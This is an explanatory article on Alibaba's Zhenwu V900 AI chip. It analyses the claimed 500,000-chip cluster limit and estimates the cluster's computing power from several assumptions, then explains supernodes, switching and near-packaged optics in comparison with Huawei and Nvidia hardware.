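# Alibaba's 500,000-chip Zhenwu V900 supercluster

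## What did Alibaba announce, and what is a 500,000-chip cluster?

The Zhenwu V900 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip from T-Head, the chip design subsidiary of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. T-Head unveiled it on 22 September 2026 in Hangzhou, at the opening of the Apsara Conference, the annual event of Alibaba's cloud division. Alibaba said there that up to 500,000 V900s can be connected in a single cluster, a group of chips on one network that can work together on one job. This is the maximum the design allows, and Alibaba has not said that it is building a cluster that large. None can exist yet, because volume production of the V900 starts only in the first quarter of 2027.

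By August 2026, Alibaba's T-Head had delivered a little over 560,000 chips across the whole Zhenwu series to more than 400 customers, according to 钟 (2026) in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线*. A single cluster at the stated limit of 500,000 chips would hold nearly as many.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), also announced that day that the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, plans to train models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. He said Alibaba Cloud aims to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Sean (2026) reported in *Alibaba Cloud* that Wu told investors in November that Alibaba might lower this target.

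### The wording of the claim

*阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), an article on the opening by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), reports that a single cluster built on the V900 "can scale to 500,000 cards" and "can be used for" the training and inference of frontier models (quotations translated). "Card" (卡) is the common Chinese word for an AI chip when counting them, and inference means running a finished model. The article attributes a good deal to Wu by name, but it introduces this claim only with 据介绍, roughly "according to the presentation", so it is unclear who said it.

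In *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, China Science Daily reporter 赵 (2026) used the same verb but tied the number to Alibaba Cloud's network. 赵 reported that Alibaba showed a new server containing the V900 and T-Head's own switch, network and storage chips, and that a cluster of these servers can reach 500,000 chips through a data-centre network newly designed by Alibaba Cloud. This version is more informative because the maximum cluster size is set by the switches, the cabling and the scheme by which chips find one another, rather than by the chip itself. The 500,000 figure is therefore mostly a claim about the network.

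网易's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), a column on a self-publishing platform, has the plainest wording, calling 500,000 the "design upper limit" (设计上限) of a single cluster. The figure appears in its account of a presentation by Li Feifei, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. The column is less authoritative than the two news reports, but its phrase agrees with theirs.

Alibaba had also used the phrase "can scale to" in August, when it put its previous chip, the Zhenwu M890, on sale in the cloud. According to 钟, the published specifications for its High-Performance Network 8.0 stated that the network "supports" up to 130,000 chips of mixed types in one cluster and "can scale to" the million-chip level. The second figure is almost eight times the first, so "can scale to" plainly meant something looser than "supports". The September statement about the V900 used only "can scale to". This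 doesn't mean the newer network is half as capable as the old one, because the 500,000-chip and million-chip figures may rest on different assumptions about chips, link speeds and layout. But the August specifications are a good reason not to read "can scale to" as a description of a configuration that Alibaba has assembled or tested.

Some of this caution disappeared in English. *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) directly attributed to Wu the claim that a single cluster "can hold up to 500,000 of the chips". Its next sentence said that "the resulting machine" "will power" frontier training and inference, whereas The Paper had written "can be used for". This changed a description of what the design could do into a prediction about a particular machine. The headline of *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026) said the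 chip supports a "500,000 chip supercluster". Read strictly, that describes only what the chip supports, but "supercluster" suggests a specific physical machine, and the Chinese reports mention only a "single cluster". *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032* (Amir, 2026) stayed closer to the original with "can scale to 500,000-card clusters". *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (Zhang, 2026) covered the chip and the power target on the day of the announcement but omitted the cluster figure.

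Alibaba Cloud repeated the claim on 19 November, the day of Alibaba's quarterly results. According to the statement, carried in 凤凰网's *中国最强自研AI芯片来了* (2026), the next generation of supernodes (tightly linked groups of chips, explained below) uses the newly designed network, and a single cluster "can scale to" 500,000 cards. The number, the verb and the reference to the network were the same as two months earlier. In coverage of the results, 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026) and 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026) date the V900 and its supernode to the first quarter of 2027 but don't give a cluster size.

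Reports of the two announcements give no site, customer, budget or completion date for a 500,000-chip cluster. ChinaTechNews noted that Wu also did not say where the new data centres under the 20 GW target will be built. The dates Alibaba has given are for the cluster's parts, the chip and the supernode. Wu came closest to describing how the cluster would be used on the November earnings call, where he said that Alibaba was already training the next Qwen model on its own chips. He expected them to "fully support ultra-large-scale model training" by the first quarter of 2027, in the words of Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. He did not say how many chips "ultra-large-scale" training would involve.

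### Why one model needs many chips

An AI chip is specialized to multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results very fast. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that run at the same time, while an ordinary processor has at most a few hundred cores, each more versatile. Fast memory close to the arithmetic units keeps them supplied with data.

Nearly all of a language model's computation has this form. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. In each training step, a computer runs a batch of text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word). The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training run takes many thousands of steps, and each starts from the parameters the previous step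 produced.

A single chip can't do this for two reasons. The first is memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes for each: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (how the error changes as the parameter changes), and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the updates. That makes 38.4 trillion bytes. The V900 has 216 billion bytes of memory, so it would take 178 chips just to hold the model in training. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 160 trillion bytes, or 741 chips. These totals would be lower with more compact number formats and higher if they included the intermediate results of the calculation.

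The other obstacle is time. A hypothetical chip that sustains 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 such chips could share the work perfectly, they would finish in under twelve days. The sharing is never perfect, and most of the engineering in a large cluster goes into reducing the time lost as a result.

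### How the chips divide the work

The simplest division is by data. Suppose that K groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. At every step each group takes an equal share of the batch and computes a gradient from that share alone. The gradient for the whole batch is then the average of the K results:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Every copy applies the same update, which in its most basic form is

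new w = w − ηg

where w stands for the parameters and η for a small step size. Apart from rounding, the outcome is what one enormous chip would have produced from the whole batch. The price is the averaging. The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so with 10 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, every copy has 20 trillion bytes of gradient to combine with the others at every step. Spread over 1,000 chips, that is 20 billion bytes per chip. If the groups skipped the exchange, each would update its copy from different text and the copies would drift apart. Methods exist that let them drift for a while and merge them now and then, but the standard method synchronises at each step.

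Splitting the data among groups of chips works only if each group can hold the whole model, which takes hundreds of chips by the memory calculation above. Engineers therefore also split the model across the chips in each group.

Engineers can split a language model by layer. The model is a stack of layers, often around a hundred, each of which takes the output of the one below. One set of chips holds the lowest layers, another set holds the next few, and so on. This requires modest traffic between sets, because each set sends only the output of its last layer to the next. But chips sit idle for part of the time, because the last set has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first set waits at the end for the corrections to come back. With p sets of chips and the batch cut into m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves a fraction (p − 1) / (m + p − 1) of the time unused. For 8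 sets and 32 pieces, that is 7/39, or 18%.

A single layer can also be too large or too slow for one chip, in which case the layer itself is split across chips. At its core, a layer multiplies an input table X by a parameter table W. If one chip holds the left half of W and another the right half, each can compute its half of the answer independently. But the halves soon have to be combined, so the chips must exchange results, typically more than once per layer on the way up through the layers and again on the way back. Each step therefore involves hundreds of exchanges, during which arithmetic units sit idle. Splitting layers this way is worthwhile only among chips with extremely fast links.

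The last common way to split a model across chips is by expert. This applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Because different chips hold different experts, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to travel back, in every such layer. This traffic is hard to handle because almost any chip may need to send data to almost any other, and an expert that is picked often can overload its chip while other chips sit idle.

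Large training runs combine these methods. For example, a 500,000-chip run could hold 500 copies of a model, each spread across 1,000 chips and divided by layer, slice and expert. This example is hypothetical, because reports of the announcement do not describe how Alibaba would split a job. The number of useful copies is limited. Adding copies means either giving each one less text per step, which leaves its chips underused, or using a larger batch, which barely improves the update once the batch passes a certain size.

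With all four cuts, the chips must complete each exchange before starting the next step, so the slowest chip or link delays all the others.

### Supernodes and clusters

The exchanges between chips differ greatly in how often they happen and how much delay is acceptable, so AI data centres have two networks.

The scale-up network is the faster one and joins a limited group of chips, which Chinese companies call a supernode (超节点). Each chip in a supernode can address the others' memory directly, almost as if it were its own, while chips in a rack of ordinary servers have to pack data into messages. Alibaba's supernode for the M890 joins 64 chips, up from 16 in the previous generation, according to 钟. The V900's joins more than a thousand, which 赵 described as working together like one "super chip". Traffic from slicing layers is best kept on this network, along with as much of the traffic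 between experts as fits.

The scale-out network, which joins supernodes into a cluster, is much larger but slower per chip. It carries the traffic that can tolerate more delay: averaging gradients between copies of the model and passing results from one set of layers to the next. At about a thousand chips per supernode, a 500,000-chip cluster would have about 500 supernodes. The V900 claim therefore covers both how many chips a supernode can hold and how many supernodes the scale-out network can join.

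A cluster is also different from a stock of chips. A company may own 500,000 chips in a dozen cities and have no cluster larger than 50,000, because the chips do not share a network fast enough for the exchange at each training step. An operator with a 500,000-chip cluster can divide it among several smaller training runs, or use much of it for inference, where separate copies of a finished model answer different users and have no gradients to average. The Paper's sentence covers both training and inference, so even a cluster completed at the design limit would not imply that a single model was training on all 500,000 chips.

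## How much computing power would 500,000 V900 chips have?

A cluster's peak computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each one. Chipmakers normally state speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional ("floating-point") numbers that a chip can do each second. Alibaba has published the number of chips but not the V900's speed, so any total for 500,000 V900s is an estimate. Depending on the assumptions, it is between about 170,000 and 910,000 times the speed of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that analysts often use as a unit for comparing clusters.

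### What Alibaba has published

T-Head's specification sheet for the V900, as ChinaTechNews reported, lists 216 gigabytes (GB) of memory and links that carry 1,200 GB a second to other chips. The V900 natively handles numbers from 32 bits long (FP32) down to 4 bits (FP4). Alibaba also says it has three times the performance of the M890. In both of the last two generations, claimed performance has grown much faster than memory or link speed, going by the figures that TechNode (2026) gave for the Zhenwu 810E and Alibaba (2026) gave for the M890:

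| | 810E | M890 | V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Link speed to other chips | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Claimed performance | – | 3 × 810E | 3 × M890 |

Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* reproduces T-Head's roadmap from May, which already gave the V900 216 GB of memory, 1,200 GB/s links and a threefold gain in performance. By September, only the release date had changed, from the third quarter of 2027 to the first. The threefold gain was therefore a target more than a year before the planned release, and since the figure has not changed, it is probably still a rounded design goal rather than a measurement.

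At 216 GB each, 500,000 V900 chips would have 108 petabytes of memory. That is enough for 675 training copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model, at 160 terabytes each. Matching that memory would take 1.35 million H100s, which have 80 GB each.

The day after the launch, Downing noted that "even a theoretical FLOPS figure remains elusive". The Taiwanese finance magazine 理財周刊 reported in *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026) that Alibaba had also not disclosed the power draw, the manufacturing process, the foundry or the memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its own memory). Alibaba Cloud's statement of 19 November, carried by 凤凰网, still gave no speed. By early December no analyst or benchmark appears to have provided one either, which is unsurprising for a chip that customers cannot yet buy. The closest evidence about the process comes from T-Head's M890, which uses a process that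 Chinese foundries can run without US-controlled lithography equipment, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens*.

### Why "three times" says little by itself

A chip has a different top speed for each number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent (which sets the rough size) and 23 for the digits. BF16, a common format for training, keeps the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 bits for the digits. FP4 usually has 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit, which allows 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Chips make such coarse numbers usable by storing them in blocks that share a scaling factor. ChinaTechNews reported that the V900 supports more kinds of scaling factor and more block sizes than before.

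Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory traffic. On many AI chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the FLOP/s. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, peaks at about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, 5,000 trillion in FP8 and 10,000 trillion in FP4. A company could therefore quote its old chip in BF16 and its new one in FP4, and announce a fourfold gain without making its circuits any faster.

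Nvidia's figures often include another doubling for sparsity, which lets the chip skip calculations when half of the parameters are zeros in a fixed pattern. *HuaWei Ascend 910B* lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic units as the H100. Without sparsity, the figure is 989 trillion. Large training runs rarely use sparsity, so the lower figure is the right one for calculating H100 equivalents.

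The workload matters as much as the format. When a chip generates text for a few users, it has to read the model's active parameters from memory for each new token, and it does only about two operations with each parameter. The arithmetic units mostly sit idle, so a chip with faster memory generates text faster. Training uses each parameter on thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic speed matters much more.

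Tests of other chips show that the gap in measured performance can be much smaller or larger than the gap in peak speed. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compared two unnamed cards, one with 17.9% of the other's peak speed. The weaker card was 7% behind with 8 users and 64% behind with 256 users. In Nvidia's August test of a DeepSeek model, Blackwell servers produced 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as H200 servers, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026). Yet a Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the H200's peak speed in BF16, and it draws more power.

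Alibaba has not said which format or workload its "three times" claim applies to. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) called it a gain in "computing performance", which suggests arithmetic, while 赵 wrote only "performance".

### An estimate from Nvidia's H20

Mujtaba's article offers a way to put a number on the V900, because its headline says that Alibaba claims three times the performance of Nvidia's H20 for the M890. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export controls on China, and it peaks at 148 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. If both triplings apply to BF16 arithmetic, then:

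M890: 3 × 148 trillion = 444 trillion FLOP/s

V900: 3 × 444 trillion = 1,332 trillion FLOP/s

In H100s: 1,332 / 989 = 1.35

Cluster: 500,000 × 1.35 ≈ 670,000 H100 equivalents

The 500,000 chips would have a peak of about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, but a real training run would achieve only part of that. 理財周刊 pointed out that 500,000 chips working at 30% of their peak would get less done than 300,000 of the same chips at 60%.

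The comparison with Nvidia's H20 has the weakest support. Alibaba's own article on the M890 compares the chip only with the 810E and does not mention the H20. The H20 comparison seems to date from January, when T-Head released the 810E's specifications. TechNode wrote then that the 810E was comparable to the H20 "according to industry insiders". TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that based the comparison on "key specifications". In May TrendForce wrote that the M890 was said to be three times as fast as the 810E, and that the 810E was reportedly comparable to the H20. Together these statements imply "three times the H20", so the headline claim may combine Alibaba's ratio with an anonymous comparison from four months earlier.

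Yicai Global's *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* reported that the 810E was better than Nvidia's A800 and comparable to the H20. The comparison was probably not about BF16 speed, because the A800 reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, more than twice the H20's speed, and a chip that beat it would also far outperform the H20. The H20 has more memory than the A800, with 96 GB, the same as the 810E, and about twice the bandwidth. "Comparable" may therefore refer to memory size or text generation, in which case 148 trillion FLOP/s is the wrong starting point.

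The estimate could be too high or too low. If the 810E really beat the A800 in BF16, tripling its speed twice would put the V900 above 2,800 trillion FLOP/s, faster than Blackwell. This is hard to believe, partly because it would also put the M890 above 930 trillion, far more than anyone has reported.

### How much the total could change

Mujtaba also gave a direct figure for the M890 of 600 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, a 16-bit format that normally runs at the same speed as BF16. Peddie gave the same number in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*. This figure doesn't fit the H20 claim, because it is about four times 148 trillion. Mujtaba called it comparable to Nvidia's A100, which reaches 312 trillion normally and 624 trillion with sparsity. The 600 trillion may therefore include sparsity, in which case the ordinary figure would be 300 trillion.

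A second possibility is that T-Head compared chips in different number formats. If it compared the M890 in FP8 with the 810E in BF16, the threefold gain would shrink to 1.5 times in a like-for-like comparison. The same could be true of the V900's tripling, though there is less reason to suspect it. Alibaba had already listed native support down to FP4 for the M890, so T-Head could easily have compared the two chips in the same format, although 理財周刊 treated FP8 and FP4 as additions in the V900.

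| Assumption | V900 in BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | H100 equivalents in 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| M890 reaches 600 trillion without sparsity | 1,800 | 910,000 |
| M890 is three times the H20 in BF16 | 1,332 | 670,000 |
| M890 reaches 600 trillion only with sparsity | 900 | 455,000 |
| As for the H20, but one tripling mixes FP8 and BF16 | 666 | 337,000 |
| As for the H20, but both triplings mix formats | 333 | 168,000 |

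The total could be similarly low if the gains were measured on memory-bound work, such as generating text. T-Head raised memory capacity by half in each generation. If arithmetic speed also rose by only half each time, starting from the H20's level, the V900 would reach 148 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 333 trillion FLOP/s, the same as in the bottom row. But memory bandwidth alone can hardly explain the two triplings. It would have to reach nine times the H20's 4 terabytes (TB) a second, or 36 TB/s, well above the 22 TB/s that mirrorfrog.pages.dev's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform Deep Dive* gives for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip.

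The 670,000 figure is a fair middle estimate, but it could be too high by a factor of two or more, or too low by a smaller factor.

### Is it the most powerful AI chip in China?

Wu called the V900 "the most powerful AI chip in China today", according to ChinaTechNews. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, and Alibaba Cloud's November statement both limited the claim to Chinese chips and to computing performance. 赵 called the V900 "leading" (领先), which is weaker than "strongest" (最强). Peddie (2026), in *Alibaba builds its own AI stack*, noted that the claim comes from Alibaba and that independent performance data remain limited.

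Huawei, Alibaba's main Chinese rival, publishes more performance figures. Huawei says a supernode of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips, its current generation, delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in FP8, or about 1,000 trillion per chip. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) gave twice that for FP4. If BF16 runs at half the FP8 speed, the Ascend 950 reaches about 500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, and the V900 would be faster in every row of the table except the last.

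In BF16, the V900 would be faster than Huawei's older Ascend 910C under the top three assumptions and slower under the other two. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists 384 of the Huawei chips at about 300,000 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity, or 781 trillion each.

But the V900 will also compete with Huawei's Ascend 960DT, which should be ready in the same quarter, the first of 2027. Five days before Alibaba's launch, Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced that the 960DT would reach 2,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 4,000 trillion in FP4, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. To match it, the V900 would need about 1,000 trillion in BF16, three quarters of the middle estimate. So Alibaba's claim could still hold once the 960DT is out, but only if the "three times" figures refer mostly to real gains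 in arithmetic. Another version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter of 2027 and should reach 8,000 trillion in FP4, compared with a middle estimate of about 5,300 trillion for the V900.

On published figures, the 960DT has 288 GB of memory, a third more than the V900, and faster links, which 理財周刊 lists at 2.2 TB/s against the V900's 1.2 TB/s. Its memory bandwidth is 9.6 TB/s, which ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) describes as 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950. In October, Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese competitor, showed its Tiangai 300 running beside an H200 and matching it in the tests demonstrated, according to 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*.

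### Against Nvidia's current chips

The V900 is much slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's current chips. Its FP4 speed in the table is four times the middle BF16 estimate, assuming speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved. The Blackwell row describes the version in Nvidia's GB200 servers.

| Chip | FP4 (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu V900 | about 5,300 (estimate) | 216 GB | not published | 1.2 TB/s |
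| Ascend 960DT | 4,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 10,000 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 to 50,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |

Rubin's speed is given as a range because mirrorfrog.pages.dev, which is not an Nvidia site, labels the 50,000 trillion figure as including sparsity. If sparsity doubles the speed, as it does on earlier chips, the speed without it would be 25,000 trillion. Even at that lower speed, about 107,000 Rubin chips would match the FP4 peak of 500,000 V900s, as would about 266,000 Blackwells. But the V900 has more memory than this Blackwell, so a model of a given size would fit on fewer V900s.

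## How are about a thousand chips joined into one supernode?

A supernode consists of AI chips, switch chips that pass data between them, and the cables or fibres that connect the two. Alibaba's switch chip is T-Head's ICN Switch; TrendForce noted that ICN stands for Inter-Chip Network. 赵 reported that this switch lets more than a thousand V900s exchange data at full speed. The largest supernode Alibaba rents out today joins 64 chips, so the V900 supernode must be about sixteen times as large.

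### From chip to switch

The simplest way to connect chips is to run a link between every pair. For 16 chips this takes 120 links, but for 1,024 it would take 523,776, and each chip would have to divide its bandwidth among 1,023 others. With a switch, each chip needs links only to the switch, which forwards each packet to its destination. A chip can then use all its bandwidth to send to one other chip, or split it among many, as needed.

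A single switch chip is too slow to carry all this traffic, so several work side by side. In a technical account of its Panjiu AL128 server, Alibaba Cloud described a rack with 64 AI chips at the front and eight switch units at the back, each with one or two switch chips. Every AI chip is linked to every switch unit, so data passes through only one switch between any two AI chips.

The M890's figures fit this layout. Alibaba says the ICN Switch 1.0 has a capacity of 25.6 terabits per second (Tbps). Split among 64 AI chips, that gives each one 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), or 50 GB/s. An M890's links carry 800 GB/s. If that figure is the total for both directions, as Nvidia's link speeds are, each M890 needs links to 8 switch chips. If it counts only one direction, each needs links to 16.

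### Shared memory

赵 also reported that the V900 supernode has unified memory addressing. Every byte in a chip's memory has a number, its address, which programs use to fetch it. Unified addressing extends the numbering to all the chips in the supernode. For 1,024 V900s, an address could be 48 bits long, with 10 bits for the chip (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and 38 for the byte within that chip's 216 GB. A program on chip 5 can then read a byte held by chip 700 with the same instruction it uses for local memory. The hardware sends a small request through a switch, and chip 700 returns the data.

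T-Head has not published its address format, so the 48 bits are only an illustration. But Huawei gives the limit of its Atlas 950 supernode as 256 TB, which is exactly what 48 bits can address if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes.

Ordinary servers exchange messages through network cards instead. According to Alibaba Cloud, AI chips are bad at managing these cards because their arithmetic units run the same instruction in large groups. Managing a card takes many small, varied steps, which leaves most of the units idle.

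The pooled memory of 1,024 V900s would be:

1,024 × 216 GB = 221,184 GB ≈ 221 TB

The M890 supernode has 9.2 TB of memory, and sixteen 810Es have 1.5 TB. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model would take the 160 TB estimated earlier, which would fit into one V900 supernode.

But a chip reads its own memory much faster than another chip's. Nvidia's Blackwell reads its own memory at 8 TB/s but can receive at most 0.9 TB/s over its links. The V900 could receive 0.6 TB/s, if its 1,200 GB/s of link bandwidth counts both directions. Software therefore still has to place the data each chip uses most in that chip's own memory.

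### Why the links have to be so fast

As a rough example, suppose 8 chips split a layer of 805 million parameters and process 8,192 tokens at once, with each token represented by 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes. Each chip does part of a multiplication and gets a partial result of 134 megabytes (MB), and the chips then have to add the eight partial results together. With the standard method, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 134 = 235 MB to do this. The chips do it twice per layer as data moves forward through the model, so each chip sends 470 MB per layer.

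Arithmetic per chip: 2 × 805 million × 8,192 / 8 = 1.65 × 10¹² operations

Time at 500 trillion operations a second: 3.3 milliseconds

Exchange inside the supernode, at 600 GB/s: 0.8 milliseconds

Exchange over the scale-out network, at 100 GB/s: 4.7 milliseconds

The 100 GB/s figure is the upper end of the 400 to 800 Gbps per chip that Alibaba Cloud gave for the AL128's scale-out network. The exchange adds about a quarter to the layer's time on the scale-up network and would more than double it on the scale-out network. Software can hide part of the delay by doing other work during the exchange, but it can't fully hide an exchange that takes longer than the arithmetic.

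Splitting experts across chips produces even more traffic. If the router sends each token to 8 experts on other chips, the token's 16 kilobytes of data travel out eight times and eight results come back, in every mixture-of-experts layer. When a model generates text, the amount of data is small, but each token has to wait for a round trip in every such layer. On the M890 supernode, data takes less than 150 nanoseconds to travel between chips, according to 钟. For a model with 100 such layers, the wait is about 30 microseconds per token. 智东西's *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (2026) gives 7 microseconds per round trip for links before Huawei's latest design, which would make the wait 700 microseconds.

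Estimates of the benefit vary widely. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), a Lenovo manager put the efficiency gain over traditional servers at more than 30%. Alibaba Cloud claimed 50% better inference performance for the AL128 with the same computing power. Huawei simulated a cluster of 100,000 chips and found that supernodes of 4,000 chips raised utilisation to 2.75 times the level with 8-chip servers, 智东西 reported. If utilisation with supernodes were 60%, which would be very good, it would be only 22% with 8-chip servers. All three companies sell supernodes, and they measured different things.

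### From 16 chips to 64, and the limits of one layer

The ICN Switch allowed the step from 16 chips to 64, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*. The AL128 rack holds 128 AI chips. Alibaba Cloud describes them as an upper and a lower group of 64, each with its own scale-up network, although TrendForce relayed a report that all 128 operate as a single computer. Alibaba Cloud says that a single group of 128 will come later and needs switch chips with 128 ports. Yicai's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* also reports that the ICN Switch connects 64 M890s at full bandwidth.

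Alibaba's statement that the AL128 has "petabyte-per second" internal bandwidth is also hard to match with the chip's specifications. The links of 128 M890s total about 0.1 petabytes a second (PB/s), so Alibaba's figure must either include other traffic or be very loosely rounded.

Alibaba Cloud originally expected to need far fewer than a thousand chips per supernode. In its account of the AL128, which it unveiled at the 2025 Apsara Conference, it called 128 chips the most cost-effective size for a scale-up network, even for the 10-trillion-parameter models it expected within two or three years. The main reason was that a second layer of switches would add delay. If all traffic passes through a single layer, every AI chip needs a port on every switch chip it uses, so the number of ports limits the size of the supernode. A second layer removes this limit but makes some data pass through three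 switches instead of one. Alibaba Cloud thought the larger size was not worth the extra delay for inference.

A white paper presented at the same conference described a more ambitious design. According to Alibaba Cloud's summary of the paper, *How Alibaba’s UPN512 Redefines AI Scale‑Up Networking with Optical Interconnects*, the design joined 512 chips through one layer of switches and would later join more than 1,000. The V900 supernode is about that size.

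T-Head has not said whether the V900 supernode uses one layer of switches or two. With 100 Gbps links, a single layer for 1,024 chips would need switch chips of 102.4 Tbps, four times the capacity of the ICN Switch 1.0. Two layers of 64-port switches could join up to 2,048 chips, so the existing switch would be large enough, but the second layer would add delay.

### The AL64 server

On 22 September, Alibaba Cloud presented a new server, the Panjiu AL64, at Apsara. 看点时报's *全球首发SNPO光互连超节点服务器亮相云栖大会* (2026) reported that one machine holds 64 AI chips and that the scale-up network can extend to 1,024 chips without "convergence" (收敛), meaning that links between machines have as much capacity as the links inside them. This would take 16 machines. The server allows each compute module to draw up to 3,500 watts, but the article doesn't say how many chips a module holds or which chip would need that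 much power.

The machine has 51.2 Tbps of optical switching and 64 optical ports of 800 Gbps each, which also total 51.2 Tbps. Divided among 64 chips, this is 100 GB/s per chip in each direction, a sixth of what a V900 can probably send. If this were the machine's entire optical capacity, it could not link 1,024 V900s without loss of bandwidth. The 51.2 Tbps may therefore describe one of several switches in each machine. The ports may also belong to the scale-out network, since Alibaba Cloud gave the same maximum of 800 Gbps per chip for the AL128's scale-out network.

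The AL64 will probably carry the V900. 赵 didn't name the server that Alibaba showed with the V900 inside, and 看点时报 described the AL64 as compatible with Zhenwu and other chips without naming the V900. Both descriptions come from the same day of the same conference, and "more than a thousand" chips at full bandwidth matches 1,024 without convergence. However, 看点时报 wrote that large-scale deployment tests of the optical links had already begun on the AL64. The V900 was not yet in volume production, so those tests probably used other chips.

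### Why copper runs out of reach

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a copper cable, and faster at higher frequencies. Ethernet standards allow for about 2 metres of plain copper cable at 100 Gbps per lane (one stream of bits in one direction) and about 1 metre at 200 Gbps. That is enough inside a rack, but a supernode of 256 or more chips has to spread over several racks because, according to Alibaba Cloud, a rack of 128 is already close to the limits of power, cooling and space. The number of cables is also a problem. A V900 that sends 600 GB/s needs 48 lanes of 100 Gbps in each direction, so 1,024 chips need about 49,000 lanes in each direction.

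Light in a glass fibre loses very little strength over such distances, and fibres are much thinner than copper cables. Alibaba Cloud listed the disadvantages of optics as higher cost, higher power consumption and lower reliability. In 2025 it expected optics to take over once a scale-up network reached 256 chips, lanes reached 448 Gbps and the cost fell to that of copper. The optical modules it has now chosen start at about 100 Gbps per lane, so the size of the supernode seems to have forced the change well before lane speed would have.

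Longer fibre still adds delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre in glass, so 20 metres of fibre add 100 nanoseconds, two thirds of the M890's limit for a whole trip between chips.

### Near-packaged optics

Data centres have long used plug-in optical modules, which sit in the front panel of a server or switch. The electrical signal has to cross the circuit board to reach them, and it arrives so distorted that most modules contain a processor to restore it. A technician can replace a broken module in minutes, but the modules are bulky and the processor adds cost, heat and delay.

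In co-packaged optics (CPO), the part that turns electrical signals into light sits in the same package as the switch or AI chip. This gives the shortest electrical path and the most bandwidth for the space. But it also ties the chip to one optical design, makes manufacturing harder, and means an optical fault can disable an expensive chip.

Near-packaged optics (NPO) place this part in a separate module on the circuit board, beside the chip. The electrical path is short enough to do without the restoring processor, and a company can change its optical supplier without redesigning the chip. But technicians have to open the machine to replace a module, and the modules take up board space. The white paper put the cost of plug-in modules without the processor about 30% below that of ordinary ones, and the cost of NPO another 10% lower, which makes NPO about 37% cheaper than ordinary plug-in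 modules. Both types use about half the power of ordinary modules.

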